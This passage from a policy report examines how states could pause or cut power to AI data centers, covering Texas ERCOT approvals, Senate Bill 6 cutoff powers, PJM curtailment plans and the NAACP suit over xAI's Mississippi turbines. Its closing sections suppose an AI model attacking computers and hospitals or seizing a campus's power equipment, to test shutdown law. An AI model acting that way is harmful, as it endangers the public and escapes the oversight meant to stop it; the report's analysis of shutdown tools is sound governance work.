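Maine's moratorium bill, LD 307, failed after Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one planned data center "that enjoys strong local support from its host community and region," Tom's Hardware reported. New York's order is less open to this objection because its cutoff lets the most advanced projects continue. That also makes it a weaker halt, since those projects are the closest to construction.

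Of the 14 states whose legislatures had considered a moratorium by June 2026, Maine and New York passed bills, and neither bill had become law by early December. On this record, legislation is a slow way to stop construction. New York's governor put a narrower pause into force in one day, less than six weeks after the legislature passed its bill.

Other local governments besides Lysander have adopted their own pauses. Inside Climate News reported in July that a Maryland county had adopted a two-year pause, and Loudoun County, Virginia, known for its concentration of data centers, adopted one in September. Local pauses apply to zoning and site plans, which Executive Order 62 does not cover, so a state and a county acting together could block a project at both stages. A county acting alone can only move the project, because the developer can look for land across the county line.

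### Projects that no longer need a decision

A pause leaves permit applications undecided, so it does not affect a developer who already has the permits. Courts in most states protect an owner who has built in reliance on a valid permit, and an agency normally has to show a violation or some other cause set out in law to revoke one.

Delay can help the owner of a running data center, because an air operating permit normally remains in force until the agency decides on a renewal application filed on time. If the agency put that application on hold, as New York has done with applications for new construction, the generators could keep running under the existing permit terms. To stop them, the agency would have to deny the renewal or revoke the permit, and the owner could contest either decision.

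Agencies have faster powers for pollution emergencies. The Clean Air Act requires every state's plan to include authority to act against pollution that endangers the public. Backup generators seldom create that danger, because they run mostly for tests and during outages. Even if the state shut them all down, the computers would keep running on grid power.

A campus that is still growing, such as Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, is more exposed. If Indiana adopted an order like New York's, the state could hold up any incomplete applications for generators for later buildings.

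### The dispute over xAI's turbines

If generators are a data center's main source of power, air permits offer a way to shut down computers that are already running. The best test so far involves Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its owner, xAI (which SpaceX has since absorbed and renamed SpaceXAI), powers it with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it would not need air permits for these turbines. The regulator called them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would run for less than 12 months. The company started with 18 turbines that August. It had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by the end of July, none with an air permit, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The regulator said that xAI did not have to give notice when it added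 turbines of this type.

Mounting the turbines on trailers is a weak basis for an exemption. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The EPA wrote in the preamble to a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions that a turbine can be mounted on a trailer "and still be considered stationary." That rule covers pollution limits for new turbines, not the construction permits at issue in Southaven, so the two sides can still argue over how much the EPA's statement matters.

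#### The lawsuit

Mississippi did not act against the turbines, so the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows citizens to sue polluters. The suit covers the 27 turbines installed by December 2025, which can generate at least 495 MW and could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, according to the complaint as Stan (2026) summarizes it in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each turbine as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. That would be a serious cost even for a company of xAI's size, but courts often impose much less than the maximum.

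In May the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would shut the turbines down before trial, Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported. The company's response is the best evidence that such an order would halt AI operations. It argued that a sudden loss of power would cause its chatbot, Grok, to largely stop functioning and would disrupt other AI services, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). A company fighting an injunction has an incentive to emphasize the damage, but 495 MW is about 40 percent of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 now requires, and xAI had many more turbines by then.

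The federal government sided with xAI. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, supported by a Pentagon declaration describing the military's reliance on xAI's model. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests," according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reported that in October xAI told a federal appeals court that the military was using Grok to select targets in an ongoing conflict.

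Trial judge Debra Brown has rejected both attempts to end the case, the Justice Department's on October 19 and xAI's on October 30. In the second ruling, Brown held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air plan. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

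On October 23 the Justice Department filed a new claim asking Brown to declare that the suit can't continue over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The department argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law. Brown rejected a similar argument from xAI in an October 30 opinion, reasoning that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

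#### What Mississippi could have done

A state regulator could move faster than private plaintiffs. The NAACP asked for an injunction on May 6, and the court scheduled the hearing for August 24, 110 days later, which is longer than many frontier training runs. A regulator that believed the turbines needed permits could have refused the exemption in July 2025, before any of them ran, or ordered xAI to stop using them later. The Justice Department's main argument would not apply to such an order, because it concerns private groups enforcing federal law, not a state enforcing its own air plan. The federal government could still raise national security in other ways.

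On July 30, 2026, Mississippi's regulator issued an order, which xAI accepted, that set dates for retiring the 69 turbines. The first retirements were due on August 18, most of the turbines must stop by April 2027, and the last must stop by July 14, 2027. The regulator also let 13 turbines run past the original 12-month limit, three of them by as much as five months, because supply problems had delayed their permanent replacements. Mississippi thus chose to protect the data center from a sudden loss of power, whereas in an AI emergency a state would want to cause one.

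Colossus 2's computers are in Tennessee, but its turbines are in Mississippi, so Tennessee's air regulators can't order the turbines shut down. A Tennessee governor who wanted to halt Colossus 2 this way would need Mississippi's help, and Mississippi's governor has asked the court to end the case.

The opportunity is also shrinking. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the Southaven site, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. xAI says it is building a 1.2 GW plant under that permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP alongside Earthjustice, appealed the permit in April. It argues that xAI never showed that the plant wouldn't harm air quality, and that the board should have required offsets because the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard.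 If the permit survives, xAI will no longer depend on the disputed exemption, and a regulator who wanted to stop the permanent turbines would have to find a permit violation. xAI could often fix a violation by installing better pollution controls while the computers kept running.

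## Approval to connect to the grid

Colossus 2 is unusual in depending so heavily on its own turbines. Most large data centers take their power from the grid, so a developer with every environmental permit still needs approval to connect. Texas used this requirement in August 2026, when ERCOT stopped approving power for new large data centers on the day the governor told it to. Approvals had not resumed by early December.

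### From request to power

Interconnection begins when a developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power by a certain date. After engineers study the request, the developer signs an agreement that settles who pays for new lines and substations. Before construction, the developer posts a security deposit that the utility can draw on if the project fails. The utility then builds the connection and energizes the site (switches on the power).

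Texas requires an extra step at the end of the process. Since October 2025, Texas utilities have needed ERCOT's approval for any new request to energize a large load, under ERCOT's *All new requests to energize a Large Load* (2025). The site must also have completed one of ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments, which test whether the grid stays stable as new power plants and large customers come online. Missing an assessment can delay a developer by three months.

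A delay costs the developer more when it comes later in the process. A developer waiting for a grid study may have only an option to buy farmland, while one waiting for energization has finished buildings, perhaps full of expensive chips.

### The duty to serve and the ban on undue discrimination

Under the duty to serve, a utility must serve any customer in its territory who accepts its lawful terms. In Texas, section 37.151 of the Utilities Code requires a utility to serve every consumer in the area where the state has certified it to operate. A related rule bans undue discrimination, which means treating similar customers differently without a good reason. Regulators generally allow different treatment that follows from a difference in cost, size or risk to the grid. For example, utilities charge a factory less per unit of electricity than a home because the factory is cheaper to serve.

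Together, the two rules make it hard for a utility to defend a flat refusal. A utility that agreed to serve a steel mill but not an AI company of the same size would have to justify the difference by something about the AI company's demand for power, such as how suddenly it rises and falls. The danger of the company's models would not count, because it does not affect the cost or reliability of supplying electricity.

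However, neither rule entitles a customer to immediate power or to the same terms as a household. A utility can make a new customer wait until the grid can carry the extra demand, and it can ask for a deposit. A commission can put large loads in their own class and approve a special tariff, which is a published set of rates and terms for everyone in that class. A state therefore has considerable freedom to slow data centers through queues and conditions, but much less to single out one developer. A pause on every site above 75 MW is easier to defend than a pause on one company's campus, but it also stops sites unrelated to frontier AI.

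### AEP Ohio's pause

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus, kept new data centers in central Ohio waiting for more than two years without any order from the state. It stopped signing service agreements with them in March 2023, saying that its transmission lines could not carry the demand and that new lines would take years to build. Data centers that had already signed could still connect.

By 2024 developers were asking AEP Ohio for about 30 GW of power. That May, the utility asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio to approve a tariff that would apply only to data centers. Technology companies objected that this was discriminatory because a factory of the same size would not face the same terms. The commission largely sided with the utility in July 2025. Under the tariff, a new data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it signs up for, even if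 it uses less, for up to 12 years. Its owner must also show that it can afford the project and must pay an exit fee if it backs out.

The commission's order ended the pause after 28 months. Within a few months the queue had shrunk from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to AEP Ohio. Developers dropped the other 17 GW once they had to commit money, without any official rejecting their requests. Many of those requests were probably speculative or duplicated requests elsewhere, so the tariff stopped much less than 17 GW of real construction.

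Ohio's experience suggests that a pause can last for years if a real transmission shortage justifies it. It also suggests that large-load tariffs are a poor way to stop frontier training, because minimum bills are least likely to deter companies prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on a campus.

### Connection standards under Senate Bill 6

Texas set its terms by statute. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to write standards for connecting any site whose total demand exceeds 75 MW. They apply to expansions as well as new sites. According to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a developer must show that it controls the land, pay a study fee of at least $100,000, post security for each megawatt and contribute to the cost of the connection. It must also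 disclose its backup generators and any similar request it has made elsewhere. (The law's separate provisions for cutting off large customers in a grid emergency concern sites that are already running.)

Under the commission's draft rule, a developer would post a security deposit of $50,000 per megawatt before ERCOT studied the project, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. Within 30 days of the study's completion, it would have to sign a final agreement and pay a nonrefundable fee at the same rate, with the deposit counting toward the fee. It would also pay the full direct cost of the lines and substation work needed to connect it. If the developer withdrew, the utility would recover its costs from the deposit and then return 20 percent of what was left.

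The commission took comments on that draft until April 17, 2026. Since July 11, ERCOT has used Batch Zero, its new procedure for studying large loads as a group, to apply many of the same standards, including the $50,000 deposit, proof of site control and the disclosures.

These standards give Texas lawful grounds to reject a project based on its readiness, who pays for it and its effect on the grid. A developer with land, money and a completed study could meet all the standards even if experts were alarmed by the model it was training.

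### The Texas pause

Before ERCOT's Batch Zero, transmission utilities studied large loads one at a time. The number of requests overwhelmed that system. ERCOT's queue had grown to more than 1,800 projects by August 2026 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Batch Zero evaluates the more advanced projects together and divides the available transmission capacity among them. ERCOT first sorts them into "base load," which engineers have already studied enough, and "studied load," which still needs the joint study, and leaves out projects that don't qualify.

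ERCOT was due to tell developers on August 7 how it had classified their projects. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the heads of the commission and ERCOT, directing them to audit every data center seeking a connection before "any additional data centers are approved to move forward." He told them to deny a connection to any project that broke the commission's rules, ERCOT's rules or state law.

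Abbott (2026) put the pending requests at 474 GW, about 90 percent of them from data centers. That is more than five times the grid's record peak demand, which Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* gave as 91.1 GW, set on July 22. Developers will build far less than they requested. ERCOT officials estimated that projects totaling up to 200 GW could qualify for Batch Zero and that 65 GW was most likely to be built by 2032 (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*).

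Politics probably influenced the timing. Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development a year earlier, but he was now running for reelection, and one poll showed him ahead by one point. Many voters opposed data centers near their homes. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause "could be for one day" and called for a moratorium until the legislature met again.

#### Which projects had to wait

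The same day, ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero classifications and stopped approving energization for data centers of 75 MW or more. It applied this to cryptocurrency mines, which Abbott had not mentioned, but not to smaller data centers, although Abbott's wording covered data centers of any size. The table combines figures from Cobler with figures ERCOT (2026) gave the commission on August 20.

| Projects | Number | Effect of the pause |
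|---|---|---|
| Data centers already running | – | None |
| Data centers and crypto mines of 25 to 75 MW, not yet connected | 157 (8,766 MW) | Must answer a survey; connections continue |
| Data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more, due to start in 2026 and otherwise finished with ERCOT's process | 17 (6,608 MW) | No power until the verification ends |
| All large loads in Batch Zero | 250 to 300 (about 200 GW) | Study postponed; must pass verification |

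Law firms disagreed about whether the pause was a moratorium. Morrison Foerster called it one. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) said it was not, and Pillsbury wrote after the August 20 meeting that Texas regulators "have not halted data center development." The answer depends on how far along a project was. The pause may cause little delay for most of Batch Zero, because ERCOT has not moved its April 9, 2027, deadline for the study's results. ERCOT had already planned to verify these projects and did so earlier than planned.

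For more than four months, the pause halted 17 projects that were otherwise ready. They would grow over five years to an average of about 390 MW each. Sites of that size could matter for frontier AI, although some of the 17 may be cryptocurrency mines.

ERCOT tried to limit the damage to projects due to start in 2027. Its rules would have excluded them from the August and November stability assessments because it had not yet classified them. The commission granted an exception that let ERCOT include six projects in the first assessment and up to 17 others in the second. The projects still can't start until they pass the verification.

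#### What developers had to prove

ERCOT split the audit into two reviews. The first checks whether each large load that has not yet started qualifies for Batch Zero. Many developers had only signed statements that they met the requirements, and ERCOT planned to ask for proof. It could request contracts with builders, local approvals, bank records, and purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive. Its staff would also visit some sites due to start soon. A developer whose documents don't match its claims gets a chance to explain. One that fails the review or doesn't answer loses its place in Batch Zero and has to wait for a later study.

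The second review covers the subjects Abbott listed: public subsidies, power supply, water, effects on neighbors, and ownership. Weber (2026) reported in September that ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers. Abbott wanted to keep any project that failed to cooperate with the audit off the grid. ERCOT's August plan was milder. It provided for disqualifying developers that ignored the eligibility check, but for those that ignored the survey, it mentioned only a confidential list.

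The audit could fill part of the gap in what states know about AI data centers, although Abbott did not ask what the computers would be used for. A developer building for someone else may have to show ERCOT a binding contract with that customer, and the survey covers who owns and controls the project. An official with both pieces of information could often tell whether a campus was being built for a frontier AI developer, but not which model that company planned to train there.

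#### The position in early December

On September 3, ERCOT sent utilities its provisional classifications, which depend on each project passing verification. It planned to finish collecting information in November and file both reports by December 10, a week before the commission's December 17 meeting. In early December, the pause on energizing large data centers was still in force and ERCOT had not published its findings, so it is too soon to say how many projects the audit will remove. Abbott has promised to work with the legislature in its 2027 session on lasting rules about costs, water use, tax breaks and protections for neighbors.

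### The governor's authority over the commission

Abbott cited no law that lets a governor give the commission orders. The only statute he named was the General Appropriations Act, the state budget, under which the commission had surveyed data centers about their water and power use. He gave the poor response to that survey as a reason for the audit. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that only 28 companies had answered by late August. The low response might justify pressing companies for answers, but it does not obviously justify holding up every large data center, including those that had replied.

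Abbott also didn't invoke the state's disaster law, which would have given him command of agencies with emergency responsibilities. In an earlier letter, dated June 10, Abbott (2026) asked the commission and ERCOT to use their "existing authorities" to protect residents from the costs of data centers, and to report any "statutory limitations" that stood in the way, which suggests he knew the existing law had limits.

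Legally, the August letter looks more like a strong request than a command, because the commission is a separate agency. The governor appoints its five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and can remove one only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. In practice, the governor has much more influence than these rules give him. Abbott has been in office since 2015, so he appointed every current member, and he also chooses the chair. All three commissioners serving during the deadly blackouts of February 2021 resigned within weeks, the last of them at Abbott's request. The commission in turn oversees ERCOT.

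A letter from the governor could not change ERCOT's rules, which required it to classify projects by August 7. Only the commission and ERCOT could take legally binding action. ERCOT asked the commission for three exceptions on August 10, and the commission granted them on August 20, according to ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026). The exceptions allowed late classifications, the inclusion of unclassified projects in the stability assessments, and more time to review technical data.

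None of the three exceptions covered the 17 projects waiting to be switched on. ERCOT told the commission about the pause on these projects as an update, without requesting an exception, so the legal basis seems to be ERCOT's own power to approve energization. This is the weakest point of the Texas pause, because these developers had finished every other step and could argue that the duty to serve entitled them to power. ERCOT could reply that the duty applies only to customers who meet its conditions, and that it needed a few months to check whether they had.

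A developer would also have had trouble finding a court to hear the argument quickly. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from most lawsuits, and that complaints about its work as grid operator belong before the commission. The developer would have had to complain first to the commission, which was supervising the audit. Many companies preferred to cooperate. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that a growing group of data center operators had committed to the standards within a week of the letter.

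### A similar pause over AI

If a Texas governor feared that an AI system was dangerous, the governor could send the same kind of letter, and ERCOT could again stop approvals that day. This would be much faster than a new statute or a commission rule. It would keep a developer from switching on a new campus, or perhaps the next stage of an existing one, while officials investigated. It would not interrupt the training of a model at a site that already had power.

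The governor would still need a reason that fits electricity law. Abbott could point to 474 GW of requests, more than the grid could serve. But if ERCOT had already verified a project and found room for it on the grid, a second pause based on reliability would look like a pretext. The power demand of a large AI training run can swing sharply, so the commission could ask for more evidence of how training affects the grid, but a developer could address the swings by installing batteries.

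Governors elsewhere would find the method harder to copy. Voters elect the utility commissioners in about ten states, including Georgia, where Microsoft has its Fairwater Atlanta campus, so those commissioners don't owe their jobs to the governor. Most other states also share control of the grid with federal regulators, whose rules may limit how long a state can delay connecting a large customer.

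The Texas utility commission can ask a developer for a deed, a deposit and a list of its generators, but it has no clear authority to refuse a connection because of the model the developer plans to train. Texas legislators could remove some of the doubt by adding AI safety conditions to the standards in Senate Bill 6.

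## Cutting grid power to data centers already running

The most direct way to stop a running data center is to open the circuit breaker that connects it to the grid. Texas now requires utilities to be ready to do this at large new data centers, and PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has proposed a similar rule. Under such rules, a utility could disconnect a data center in less than an hour, but only if the grid is short of power or the data center is endangering the grid.

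### How an emergency cutoff works

Suppose a 300 MW data center joined the Texas grid in the spring of 2026, and on a hot August evening the state starts to run out of power. ERCOT's operators monitor reserves, the spare generating capacity available at short notice. When reserves fall too low, ERCOT declares an energy emergency alert, which has three levels. ERCOT doesn't need approval from the governor or the utility commission to do this.

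ERCOT first uses the help it has paid for, such as factories that have agreed to cut their demand. If that isn't enough, it can have utilities tell large data centers to run their backup generators or use less power. The last resort, at the third level, is firm load shed, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Each utility has to shed a share of the total and decides which customers to cut.

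If there is time, the utility calls the data center so that its staff can shut the computers down in an orderly way. If not, the utility's operators open a breaker remotely, usually at the substation that serves the site. The breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so almost all of the delay comes from decisions and phone calls. Batteries then run the computers for a few minutes, long enough to start backup generators or save some work.

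As reserves recover, ERCOT tells utilities how much demand they can restore, and they reconnect customers in stages to avoid causing another shortage. ERCOT ordered statewide outages of this kind four times between 1989 and 2021, and the longest lasted about three days. An outage that long would barely delay a 100-day training run.

### Three powers in Texas Senate Bill 6

During the winter storm of February 2021, millions of Texas homes lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. When Governor Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, an executive at the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat. The table lists the three ways the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) can make a data center give up grid power.

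| Section of the Utilities Code | Sites covered | Trigger | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.170(a) | Customers connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 | Firm load shed | Accept a cut by the utility |
| 37.0561(e) | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup generators for at least half their demand | ERCOT has used nearly all the emergency services it can buy | Run the generators or reduce demand |
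| 39.169 | New sites above 75 MW that share a connection with an existing power plant | An emergency, as defined in the commission's order | Meet the order's conditions |

Section 39.170(a) is the closest thing to a shutdown power. Before connecting a customer, the utility must have a procedure for cutting that customer's power and must install any equipment this requires. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible," but the section sets no minimum notice and no maximum length for the outage. It exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities but has no separate exemption for data centers.

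The cutoff date in that section of Senate Bill 6 excludes some important data centers. The requirement doesn't cover the buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus that connected in 2025, the year the campus began running. A utility might still cut their power during a load shed, but the bill doesn't require utilities to have the means ready for those buildings.

Section 37.0561(e) is much weaker as a halt because the data center can choose how to comply. If it has enough generators, it can obey the order without turning off any computers. The legislature required the connection standards to include this power. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission adopted the standards in September 2026 after dropping the nonrefundable fee in its draft.

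The law also created a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce their demand during an expected emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice. A developer training a frontier model could decline to join.

### The Crusoe order

Developers often want to build next to an existing power plant because they can get electricity sooner, but the data center then takes power that the plant had been supplying to other customers. Section 39.169 therefore gives ERCOT 120 days to study each such project and the commission another 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the project counts as approved. In October 2025 the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) reported that ERCOT planned to recommend cutting power to these data centers before other firm customers.

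The main test so far involves Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. In April 2026 the commission voted 5–0 to let a data center draw power directly from the wind farm, and regulators indicated that the data center's service could stop with an hour's notice or less, according to E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*. The order covered a 265 MW data center built by the developer Crusoe, which also planned a 260 MW one at Goodnight with Google. Both would use net metering, in which a single meter records the difference between what the wind farm produces and what the data centers consume.

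ERCOT wanted the second data center to disconnect fully in an emergency, as the first already had to. Together they would have to cut their demand by 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce. The developers called this double-counting. They argued that section 39.169 let the commission make up for the power the grid would lose when the wind farm began serving the data centers, but not control everything else on the site. ERCOT replied that this reading would let a developer pair a huge data center with a tiny power plant and keep most of its demand outside ERCOT's control, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026).

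On July 23, 2026, the commission sided with ERCOT. It reasoned that if only the first data center shut down, the second would absorb the wind farm's output before any of it reached the grid. The second data center must therefore be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes of an instruction, by opening a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable," and the operator can volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. The operator is not paid for shutting down, Utility Dive reported. The conditions bind any later owner, and the commission must review them within three to five years.

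The developers had also warned that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated those risks as something they accepted in exchange for a faster connection. That reasoning could help a state defend other shutdown terms that developers accept for the same reason. It would be less useful against a campus that connected in the ordinary way without agreeing to such terms.

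The order requires the site to leave the grid but does not require it to stop computing. According to White & Case, 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines are under construction at the wider site. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, said that sharing a site with a power plant in Texas "now essentially requires full backup capacity," though he called this an untested assumption. If he is right, the order will encourage developers to install backup power, which makes a grid cutoff less effective.

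### Disconnection for failing to ride through a disturbance

A data center can also endanger the grid by disconnecting suddenly. When lightning hits a power line, voltage may dip for a moment, and many data centers switch to backup power within milliseconds to protect their equipment. If a gigawatt of demand disappears at once, the grid has too much power, and other data centers and power plants may disconnect too.

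On July 9, 2026, the Texas commission voted 5–0 to require data centers and cryptocurrency mines to stay connected during brief grid disturbances. The rule covers facilities that received ERCOT's approval to energize on or after November 15, 2025. A facility that drops off the grid in violation of the rule may be ordered to disconnect, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

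This rule allows a data center to be disconnected because of its own electrical behavior, even when there is no power shortage. That looks more like the power a state would want over a dangerous AI project, but an owner can correct the behavior with equipment. A cryptocurrency trade group put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or up to $1 billion for a 1 GW campus, which is a small part of what such a campus costs. The first sites built to the standard were about to come online in November, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells backup power systems designed for this purpose.

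Even this rule drew objections that ERCOT had exceeded its authority. Data centers and other large industrial customers argued that ERCOT can't regulate retail customers. Katie Coleman, a lawyer for industrial power users, said ERCOT lacked the expertise to impose requirements on gas export terminals or chip factories, and that her clients would sue if it did. A commission staff member replied in a memo that the rule regulates a data center's electrical equipment and not the data center itself, just as wiring codes don't regulate homeowners. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, quotes the memo's statement that "there is no debate" that voltage and frequency disturbances threaten reliability. Neither argument would support an order based on the model a data center was training.

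### PJM and Pennsylvania

PJM's region includes Ohio, Virginia, Pennsylvania and part of Indiana. Its July 2026 auction for future generating capacity fell 6,831 MW short of what the region needs. Peak demand there may grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centers would account for roughly 30 GW of that, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

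On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve a plan that would let new data centers connect before there is enough generation to serve them. In return, those data centers would lose power before other customers in an emergency. T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments* calls the plan a virtual "pause button." The plan would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that enter service after June 1, 2027. A developer could avoid the cuts by paying for enough new generating capacity to cover its demand. If it covered only part of its demand, the rest could still be cut.

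PJM wouldn't operate the breakers. It would tell utilities to prepare and then how much demand to remove in their areas, while states and utilities would identify which data centers to cut, according to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). Data centers with backup generators could switch to them. An earlier summary by PJM (2026) likewise leaves the reduction of retail demand to action at the state level. (Separately, a federal emergency order let PJM direct data centers to run their backup generators before it cut off firm customers.)

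PJM would order these cuts before it called on existing customers who are paid to reduce their use, and several steps before it disconnected homes. That is much earlier in an emergency than Texas orders firm load shed, so PJM would probably order cuts more often than Texas does. PJM also proposed to pay data centers for the reductions, at up to half the rate it charges power plants that fail to deliver in an emergency. But the start date excludes the computers now running at Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Meta's Prometheus, both in PJM's region.

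In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued an executive order that would help put PJM's plan into effect. It calls on the state's utility commission to make every utility cut power to data centers "prior to any other customer," unless those centers have secured new capacity for all their demand. Shapiro can't compel the commission to act because it is independent, but its chair supports the plan, according to St. John in *PJM wants data centers to bring their own power. Pennsylvania’s on it*.

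Shapiro also offered faster permits to developers of data centers above 25 MW if they sign a consent order, a binding agreement with the state's environmental agency that commits them to his standards. Developers who refuse can still build but will probably face a longer review. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, generally supported Shapiro's order but warned the state not to change the rules for projects already under way.

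### Using the same switch against a dangerous AI system

Suppose Texas officials learn that an AI model being trained at a large data center campus has begun attacking computers elsewhere. The campus connected to the grid in 2026, so its utility already has the equipment to cut it off. It is a mild April day, and the grid has plenty of power.

The commission probably couldn't lawfully order the utility to use that equipment. A state agency has only the powers the legislature gives it, and section 39.170(a) provides for cuts "during firm load shed." Any conditions the commission sets under section 39.169 must be necessary for grid reliability. A utility that cut power without a legal basis would also violate its duty to serve.

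ERCOT could declare a false emergency, but this would be risky as well as dishonest. *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.076*, as published by Public.Law, allows the commission to examine how utilities carried out each load shed. Senate Bill 6 also requires ERCOT to account for these cuts when it adjusts wholesale prices during an emergency. A false emergency could therefore raise electricity prices across the market, giving companies that overpaid a reason to challenge it.

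A sudden cutoff is also more dangerous on an ordinary day than in a shortage. Disconnecting customers during a shortage brings demand back down to supply, but when the two already match, it leaves the grid with too much power. Ricardo de Azevedo, ON.energy's chief technology officer, told Webb that a sudden loss of 2.6 GW of demand in West Texas could take down the whole region's grid. Three 1 GW campuses would exceed that figure. A state that wanted to stop several campuses at once would need their operators to reduce demand gradually, perhaps over the 30 minutes allowed in the Crusoe order.

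#### Where existing law might be enough

Some AI emergencies would also be grid emergencies. If a model had taken control of the campus's power equipment and could switch hundreds of megawatts on and off, ERCOT would have a strong case for disconnecting the site to protect the grid, without anyone having to decide whether the model was dangerous in other ways.

In a real shortage, the order of cuts could also depend on what each data center's computers are doing. Senate Bill 6 already exempts critical gas facilities because of what they do. A Pennsylvania commission could plausibly decide that utilities should cut AI training before data centers that run hospital records or emergency calls, because a training run can resume from a saved copy. That would be an ordinary judgment about the harm an outage would cause, although the commission would need reliable information about each site. The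 state would still have to wait for a shortage before it could cut power on this basis.

Many states, including Texas, also let a utility disconnect a customer without notice if the utility knows of a dangerous condition. Regulators wrote such rules for hazards like faulty wiring. Officials could argue that an AI model attacking hospitals from the customer's building is a dangerous condition, but a court would probably read the phrase to mean a danger from the electricity or the equipment that carries it.

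If the AI system had caused a disaster or was about to, the Texas governor's power to commandeer private property would give the state a better argument. That power could cover the utility's breaker as well as the campus. Taking the breaker would be simpler, and the state could argue that it owed compensation only to the utility, for brief use of its equipment. The campus owner would respond that the state had indirectly shut down a business worth billions of dollars, and a court might agree.

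#### What would have to change

The simplest change to Texas law would add a second trigger to section 39.170(a). A utility would have to cut a site's power during firm load shed or when a named official found in writing that computing at the site posed an imminent danger. Legislators would also need to include sites that connected before 2026 and protect utilities from lawsuits for obeying the order. If the order covered only grid power, a site with its own generators could keep training AI models.

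Neither ERCOT nor the commission is well suited to make that finding. Coleman's complaint that ERCOT lacks the expertise to regulate a chip factory applies even more to judging an AI model. An official with access to technical advice on AI should make the finding, and ERCOT should decide how quickly the grid can safely lose the demand.

The law would also have to specify when power is restored. In a shortage, ERCOT can tell from its reserves when to reconnect customers, but there is no comparable measurement of whether an AI model has become safe. Without a time limit or a required review, a cutoff meant to last a few days could continue for months because no official wanted to take responsibility for ending it.

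A state could instead use the contract between the utility and the data center to require the data center to reduce its power demand to an agreed level when a specified state official orders it to, and to test the procedure before receiving full power. The utility commission would normally have to approve such a term for all large customers, and it might lack the authority to approve one unrelated to electricity.

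Pennsylvania's consent orders suggest a way around this problem. The state could offer faster permits to developers who signed an agreement with it to shut down in an AI emergency. Those developers would find it hard to argue later that the state had no right to enforce the agreement. But developers who expected to be ordered to shut down could refuse to sign and accept the slower review, so the state would still need a statute to cover them.

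## On-site power and moving the work to other states

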